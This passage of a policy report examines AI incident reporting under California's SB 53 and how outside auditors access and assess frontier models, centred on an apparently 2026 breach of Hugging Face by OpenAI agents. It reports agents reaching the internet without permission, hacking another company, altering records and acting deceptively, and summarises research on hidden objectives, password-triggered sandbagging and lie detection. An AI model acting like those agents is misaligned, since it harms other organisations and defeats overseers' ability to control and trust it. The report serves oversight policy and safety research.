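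The breach of Hugging Face clearly fits this definition, and the visa applications probably do too. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. It asks companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause, and it sets up channels for sharing the results with the three agencies.

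This guidance could become binding in California. SB 53 lets OES accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's, even if the standard appears only in a guidance document. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chose to follow an accepted standard would break state law by failing to meet it.

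The months before the breach show why near misses matter. According to Axios, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June. The staff who responded to the alert decided that the test did not need to stop. A duty to report near misses might have alerted an outsider to this before July. But it might also have changed nothing, because staff who thought the test could safely continue may not have recognised a near miss. A rule would work better if it listed observable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a supposedly closed environment, so that staff would not have to judge how close they had come to an accident.

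GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that included broader incident reporting, though these would need legislation (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

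Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's narrow focus on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a good argument against prescribing safeguards for dangers nobody has observed, but a weaker one against requiring near-miss reports. Near misses have already happened, and recording them is one of the main ways to tell demonstrated risks from hypothetical ones.

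A more practical objection is that a broad definition could bring a small office more trivial reports than it can handle. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California must choose how to triage information about incidents, and they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious ones. The burden depends heavily on what counts as one report. The attack on Hugging Face would have produced about 700 reports if every agent that misbehaved required its own, but only one or perhaps a handful if a company reported each underlying failure once.

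OpenAI's published cases give a rough idea of how many reports to expect. If ten developers each reported 19 cases every quarter, an office would receive 760 reports a year, or about 15 a week. A small team could read that many short notices and ask for details about the worst. The real number of near misses could be far higher, because OpenAI published only the cases it considered worth describing. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the work, such as a simple initial notice followed by a fuller report, and periodic reports for events that need no urgent response.

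Fear of punishment is a harder problem than overload. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and Alabama's sent the company a subpoena. Investigating an attack on another company is reasonable, but it may discourage a developer that has kept quiet about a similar event from disclosing it.

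### What aviation does differently

American aviation has dealt with the same fear for 50 years. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

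The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, responded by creating a national system for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

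This design addresses both objections to broad reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year, far more than AI developers are likely to produce if they group events by cause. NASA's analysts look first for urgent hazards and analyse only some reports in full. Pilots have a personal reason to report early, but reporting a crash doesn't protect the person who caused it.

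Some of this would transfer to AI. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. A state could follow aviation by protecting reports of near misses while leaving companies fully liable for accidents that harm others. It could also separate the office that receives reports from the one that punishes. California has only partly done this. Developers report to OES, and the attorney general enforces the law. But SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass incident reports to other authorities, which implies that the attorney general can see them.

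Aviation's anonymity would be much harder to copy in AI. A report about a confusing runway sign could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an account of a failed hacking test might identify the company. Pilots also protect their own licences by reporting, whereas an engineer who reports a failure may expose their employer to a lawsuit. A reporting system for AI might therefore work better if both companies and individual employees could file near-miss reports and were protected when they did.

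Aviation's reports also cannot show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. They are still useful for finding hazards nobody had thought of. To measure whether AI agents are getting safer, a regulator would need companies to report all events of a defined kind, along with how many hours their agents ran or how many tasks they attempted.

### The annual report from OES

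From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act does not expressly require OES to publish the report, although a report to the legislature is likely to become public. Individual incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the yearly report may be the only official account of them that most people see.

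The first edition could be nearly empty. It will cover 2026, a year in which the governor's office counted dozens of incidents where AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. But if officials apply the definition as they did to the Hugging Face breach, few or none of those will appear. Readers could easily mistake a low number for evidence that little went wrong. OES could reduce that risk by stating how many reports it received, including those from the public, and how many it decided did not qualify. The Act neither requires nor forbids publishing these figures.

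If OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, it will also struggle to describe them without identifying the company. It may have to remove so much detail that other developers can't learn from the failure. The quarterly summaries on internal use won't supply the missing information, because the yearly report covers only critical safety incidents.

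## How much access does an outside auditor need?

Developers write their own system cards and incident reports, so outsiders need a way to check them. How much an auditor can confirm depends on what the developer shares. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model may show that it gives dangerous answers, but cannot show that it never gives them, or that the company followed its own safety framework. Developers resist sharing more, mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. Recent experiments suggest that auditors need access to the model's internals to answer some questions, but mostly need more tests to answer others.

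### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by how much of a system an auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning | That the model can do something dangerous, or treats two groups differently on average | Bad publicity, or a rival that trains its own model on the answers |
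| Grey-box | Some internal information too, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise test scores, and weaknesses that a guided search can find | Disclosure of the model's size and parts of its design |
| White-box | The weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes an input), with the ability to retrain the model | Hidden abilities, rare failures and signs of what the model knows | Theft of the model, or misuse of a version without safeguards |
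| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal documents and staff | What caused a flaw, and whether the company kept to its framework | Leaked trade secrets, or evidence that helps someone sue |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other three kinds, and for questions about past conduct it may matter more than access to the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that agents had altered records even though, as Goyal and colleagues note, the investigators could not query the main model involved.

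Even black-box access carries some risk, since people have used it to extract training data from commercial models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that an evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to calculate details of a model's architecture. It adds that evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because developers regularly recruit from their competitors. Contracts, secure rooms and software that runs tests without releasing the weights can reduce the risk of leaks.

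### Why testing outputs is not enough

An auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs. Testing can therefore reveal a flaw but can't rule one out, because some unusual wording the auditor didn't try might still produce a dangerous answer. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor who sees only the final answer also can't study the model separately from the filters around it, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without those filters.

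With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for failures systematically instead of guessing. Researchers used this method on open models, whose weights they had, to develop several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can therefore get part of the benefit without a developer's weights, but may miss flaws that only the closed model has.

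An auditor who can retrain the model can also look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training, so the auditor can learn what a thief could do with stolen weights.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with access only to outputs has to collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the model's internal activations lets the auditor also check whether they represent the user's politics. If nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter either group in this way. Methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect, and nobody can yet thoroughly explain how a large model works.

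Information from outside the model helps auditors find the cause of a problem. Researchers who could search widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had missed. An auditor who has read the company's own test results can also focus on what the company did not test.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it shows how the system behaves, works for any design and exposes less of the company's technology. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since the minimum that every audit needs can be too little for some audits. Google went further when it lobbied the EU on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues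 call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Experiments with planted flaws

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this by giving a model a hidden objective. They trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to seek high scores from these programs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to conceal both the beliefs and the objective.

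*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This is direct evidence that access can decide the result of an audit, but it comes from one model and a single unsuccessful team. It also doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped. This matters because a developer that had deliberately planted a flaw would probably withhold the data that revealed it.

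Later work suggests that auditors might manage with less access. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On an open copy of the experiment, this method picked out words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The words included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. An auditor might learn a lot from word scores if the company supplied them for both versions of a model. But the researchers could compare the words with the list of beliefs, which a real auditor would not have.

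Wider access does not guarantee a correct answer either. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

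The second team spent up to 160 hours of staff time studying the models' answers and activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and accused all three innocent ones. The activations gave better evidence than the answers, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. The team then had up to 80 more hours and could retrain the models. It got two of the five right, slightly fewer than guessing would have on average.

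Retraining was still valuable, because a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Retraining also sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it could not reliably show which ones were. This matters less to an auditor checking whether a model can help build a weapon, because the score after retraining is a better measure of the model's ability, whatever caused the earlier score. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. Their study also had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round.

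### Access, queries and computing power

Auditors also need enough test results and computing power, but nobody had measured how these compare with access until November 2026, when Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks, called probes, as auditors. They trained each probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

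| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer passed off the answer to another input as the answer to this one | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four large language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three internal layers | The same | Text of the reply, word probabilities, then activations at six depths |
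| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

More access hardly improved estimates of fairness, measured as the gap between two groups on a scale from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model favours men should ask for many more queries before asking for the weights.

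In detecting manipulation, the level of access mattered most. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they used, because a "yes" looks the same whether it answers the auditor's question or another one. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. More queries helped only when the probe could see more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 per model.

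The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer substituted an answer that the model gave with similar confidence. When the substitution was cruder, the raw score alone was enough to catch nearly every case.

To test lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a user asked a language model whether a statement was true. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe the question and reply but not the instructions. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, on the same scale from guessing to perfect accuracy. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. So an auditor looking for this kind of lie would get most of the benefit from access to a small part of the model's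 internals, and the company could keep the rest private.

### One exchange, worked through

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes replace one resource with another. If a developer refuses to share activations, for example, an auditor might ask for more transcripts. Their results with the largest probe on two of the language models show when this works.

| Transcripts | Mistral, text and probabilities | Mistral, with one layer of activations | Qwen, text and probabilities | Qwen, with one layer of activations |
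|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.701 | 0.983 |
| 180 | 0.753 | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.987 |
| 300 | 0.778 | 0.899 | 0.782 | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts without activations (0.856) were about as good as 100 with them (0.849), so an auditor could make up for not having activations by getting ten times as many transcripts. Matching 180 transcripts with activations (0.884) took 3,000 without them (0.883), or about 17 times as many, and even 3,000 could not match 300 with activations.

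For Qwen, extra transcripts did not make up for a lack of activations. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.983, while one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.884. Averaged over all four models, 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90) were slightly worse than 100 with them (0.92). An auditor cannot tell from a model's name whether extra transcripts can replace activations, so a rule based on tests of one model could give auditors too little access to another.

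The data may understate how much extra transcripts help. Each model had fewer than 500 statements to judge, so by 3,000 transcripts, any added ones only repeated statements the probe had already seen, and transcripts with new statements might have helped more.

A larger limitation of simulations like these is that the researchers already knew which replies were lies. A real auditor seldom has thousands of labelled examples from the model being audited. When Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. An auditor who relied on such a probe could wrongly clear a model that lies in a new way.

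The simulations also left out much of what auditors ask for, including retraining, training data, internal documents and interviews. The small classifiers took only five numbers as input. A better method might also do more with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what each combination allows. The study is most useful for comparing resources, and its exchange rates should not go into a contract or a regulation.

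### How much access auditors get

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, and grey-box access with substantial information when a model's abilities jump. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information for larger jumps, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. This is a sensible starting point, but it ties access to how powerful the model is. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that access should also depend on the auditor's question, since black-box tests may be enough to measure a fairness gap even in a very powerful model.

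A short audit also limits what an auditor can examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and even the lowest would typically last a few weeks and include some private documents. The next level would take months and include staff interviews and unredacted safety cases (a company's detailed arguments that a system is safe enough). Charnock and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

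The EU's AI Office can now demand access, but elsewhere evaluators mostly depend on the developer's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Even a government body with recognised experts can therefore lose access from one model to the next.

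### Researchers without a contract

Many researchers have no agreement with a developer and test released models through ordinary accounts. They have found many ways around safeguards, such as writing requests in less common languages. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, including attempts to bypass safeguards. The companies wrote these terms to stop malicious users, but the terms also apply to researchers who want to report a flaw.

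Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Researchers also risk lawsuits under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted material. Some respond by choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with friends. Longpre and colleagues drew these examples from their own circle, so the examples can't establish how common such problems are, but they would also leave out anyone who gave up the research altogether.

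One proposal is a safe harbor for outside researchers, with two parts. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. In the technical part, it promises to avoid penalising researchers' accounts, restore any it suspends by mistake and offer an appeal. In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, protect users' data and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

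The legal promise would not protect criminals who claim to be researchers, because it depends on what a person did, and using a flaw to cause harm would break the rules. Protecting accounts is harder, since a company has to decide whether to suspend one before it knows the user's intentions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would also stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. For the same reason, they reject policies that let the company alone decide who acted in good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's did at the time.

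Companies have granted only part of this protection. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though its scope remained unclear. Other companies' protections mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre asked the US government to support broader protection. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

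In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any developer can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it covers AI safety research, including work on unintended behaviour. The safe harbor builds on a 2022 decision by the US Justice Department not to prosecute good-faith security research. A shared standard saves researchers from interpreting each company's rules, but it binds only the developers that choose to adopt it. At other companies, a researcher who finds a serious flaw may still lose the account needed to confirm it.

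## Who controls what auditors examine and publish?

An auditor who signs an agreement with a developer can see far more than a researcher with an ordinary account, but usually has to accept the developer's terms, which can determine what questions the auditor asks, what records it sees and what it may publish. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 is the best-documented case, because the investigators published most of their terms. Since then, the largest developers have promised evaluators much closer access while negotiating over how freely they may publish. In December, a California legislator proposed that the state, rather than developers, assign the evaluators.

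### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They agreed on the scope with OpenAI on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

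| Subject | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days at first, then two more visits at OpenAI's invitation, for six days in total |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board |
| Other data | On request only, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
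| Payment | No fee, but free model use worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms in general, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
| Quotation | At most 30 raw excerpts of agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report to OpenAI |

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, such as which models took part and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to shift blame from the model to the test.

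OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators found support for the end date in the transcripts, but checking the start date was outside their scope. The period left out earlier and later activity that OpenAI had described in a public talk. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

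The two sides excluded several other subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The investigators could therefore report what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless, which is probably what a regulator or Hugging Face would most want to know.

The free model use created a less obvious problem. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models behind the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but could not rule it out. Another developer's model could have checked Sol's work, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

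### A precedent with limits

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI gave the investigators access without being legally required to, and while its own investigation was still under way. It also responded to criticism. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps in their data in draft reports, OpenAI gave them a second, overlapping set of 1,196, which it had selected with a simpler and broader search. The published findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, since they included evidence that its agents had acted deceptively.

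Other auditors could copy how the investigators handled redactions. OpenAI removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This lets readers know whether the investigators thought the missing material mattered, even though readers can't see it.

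The investigators also provide part of the case for calling the inquiry constrained. In a footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. These concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

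METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, but readers still can't tell which passages it affected. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own rules on independence cannot deal with the way the prospect of future access can influence current findings. An evaluator that refuses a fee, as METR did, could still lose access by offending the company. The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents but provides little evidence about OpenAI's own conduct.

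### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators would not have to wait for an invitation after an accident. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have heard about the agents' unauthorised internet use weeks before the attack, and could have questioned the decision to continue the test.

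On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter on how this should work. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) set out their main conditions:

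- Developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
- Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
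- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
- They should be able to speak to the board, and the company should not retaliate against them.

The METR investigation would have met some of these conditions, since METR took no fee and described its terms. It would have failed the condition on editorial control, because OpenAI could redact the report.

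The letter's condition on payment prohibits rewards that depend on the findings but lets a developer pay its evaluator a fixed fee, as Anthropic chose to do. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other significant business, even if the evaluators are not involved in it.

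On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) considers them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a "White House Accord" and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the fuller arrangement Altman promised. OpenAI has no obligation to keep that promise, just as companies had none to keep the safety frameworks they weakened in 2025.

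Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources, or if companies ignore the findings. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to disable that monitoring. This gives the evaluator a definite question to test, and the published result need not reveal how the monitoring works. But if the developer alone chooses the claims, it can avoid the ones it expects to fail.

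### The talks over publication

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish.

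The companies' main fear is that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Giving evaluators the same access as employees increases this risk, because they could learn which training methods worked and which the company had abandoned. Both companies are also considering stock market listings at very high valuations, which gives them another reason to protect their secrets and a reason to avoid bad publicity.

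Evaluators face a difficulty when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI's training of the main model may include methods that competitors would like to copy, but it may also help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

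The parties have discussed two ways to prevent leaks:

- **Observers.** The company's employees would watch the embedded evaluators at work. This might deter theft, but it would also show the company what the evaluators were looking for, and staff might speak less frankly in front of a colleague. The European Union takes the opposite approach in its own evaluations, where the Commission can make a developer switch off logs of what evaluators do.
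- **Exclusivity.** Evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but also make it harder to compare companies. If the rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, each organisation would depend on a single developer for its embedded work. A rule for individuals, with a waiting period before they moved to a competitor, would protect secrets at a lower cost to independence.

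When the talks became public, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story. Approving a report is a much broader power than cutting secrets from it, because a company with that power could block the conclusion that its monitoring is inadequate, even if that conclusion revealed nothing secret.

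An agreement could protect secrets without giving the company this power. The company would have to identify each passage it wanted to remove and give a reason from a short agreed list. It could redact details but not conclusions. If the evaluator thought a cut was misleading, the published report would record the disagreement. The statement at the top of METR's report partly served this purpose, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and no outsider could settle a dispute over a redaction.

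### Conflicts of interest among evaluators

Removing the company's control over publication would not by itself make evaluators independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with each other or with the industry. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Much of the members' funding comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that has funded work on the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

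Bak-Coleman identifies several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence. Its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they examine owns them, but the standard does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. It also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As an illustration, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father, who also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

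These criticisms of the rules are persuasive, but shared connections do not show that any particular report was biased. It may also be unclear which way a bias would run. A donor with shares in a developer would benefit from a reassuring report, while one who funds work on extinction risk might prefer an alarming one. A ban on all past industry ties would shrink an already small pool of experts, but a rule against negotiating for a job during an evaluation would exclude very few people.

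Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of AI evaluation science and the field's independence. Independence is harder to judge when experts have no agreed way to measure a risk, because two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions, and an evaluator who favours the company can pass off a lenient conclusion as an honest one.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays

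Pollution is much easier to measure, and economists have used it to test how much an auditor's dependence on the client affects the audit's findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

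| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the readings? | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Independent technicians, who repeated a random sample |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

The researchers also sent technicians to take independent readings at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the technicians' readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do this, which would reduce false reports to about 6% of readings.

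Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied among plants), and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This suggests that honest audits changed the plants' behaviour as well as the audit reports, probably because managers expected the regulator to act on the results.

The prospect of future work can discourage an auditor from criticizing a client, even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a client may give its auditor $1 million of future work, and a critical report would reduce the auditor's chance of getting it from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost the auditor $400,000 on average. Random assignment removes this cost because the auditor's chance of future work no longer depends on what it reports. The same reasoning applies to an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee from the company but benefits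 from future access.

The researchers changed several things at once in the experiment, so the results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment, repeat tests and bonuses. A regulator that assigned AI auditors at random but never checked their work might therefore see a smaller benefit.

Technicians in Gujarat could also return to a chimney and measure it again. An AI evaluator's opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate cannot be checked this way, although a second evaluator could repeat a sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. Gujarat had hundreds of plants with similar equipment, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. The organisations able to examine these models have different specialities, so assigning them at random might send experts on biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity.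 A regulator could avoid this by choosing at random among the qualified organisations in each field.

Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Pollution auditors gave false reports even though a repeat measurement could have exposed them, and an AI evaluator who softened a judgement about safeguards would be much harder to catch.

### Resident nuclear inspectors

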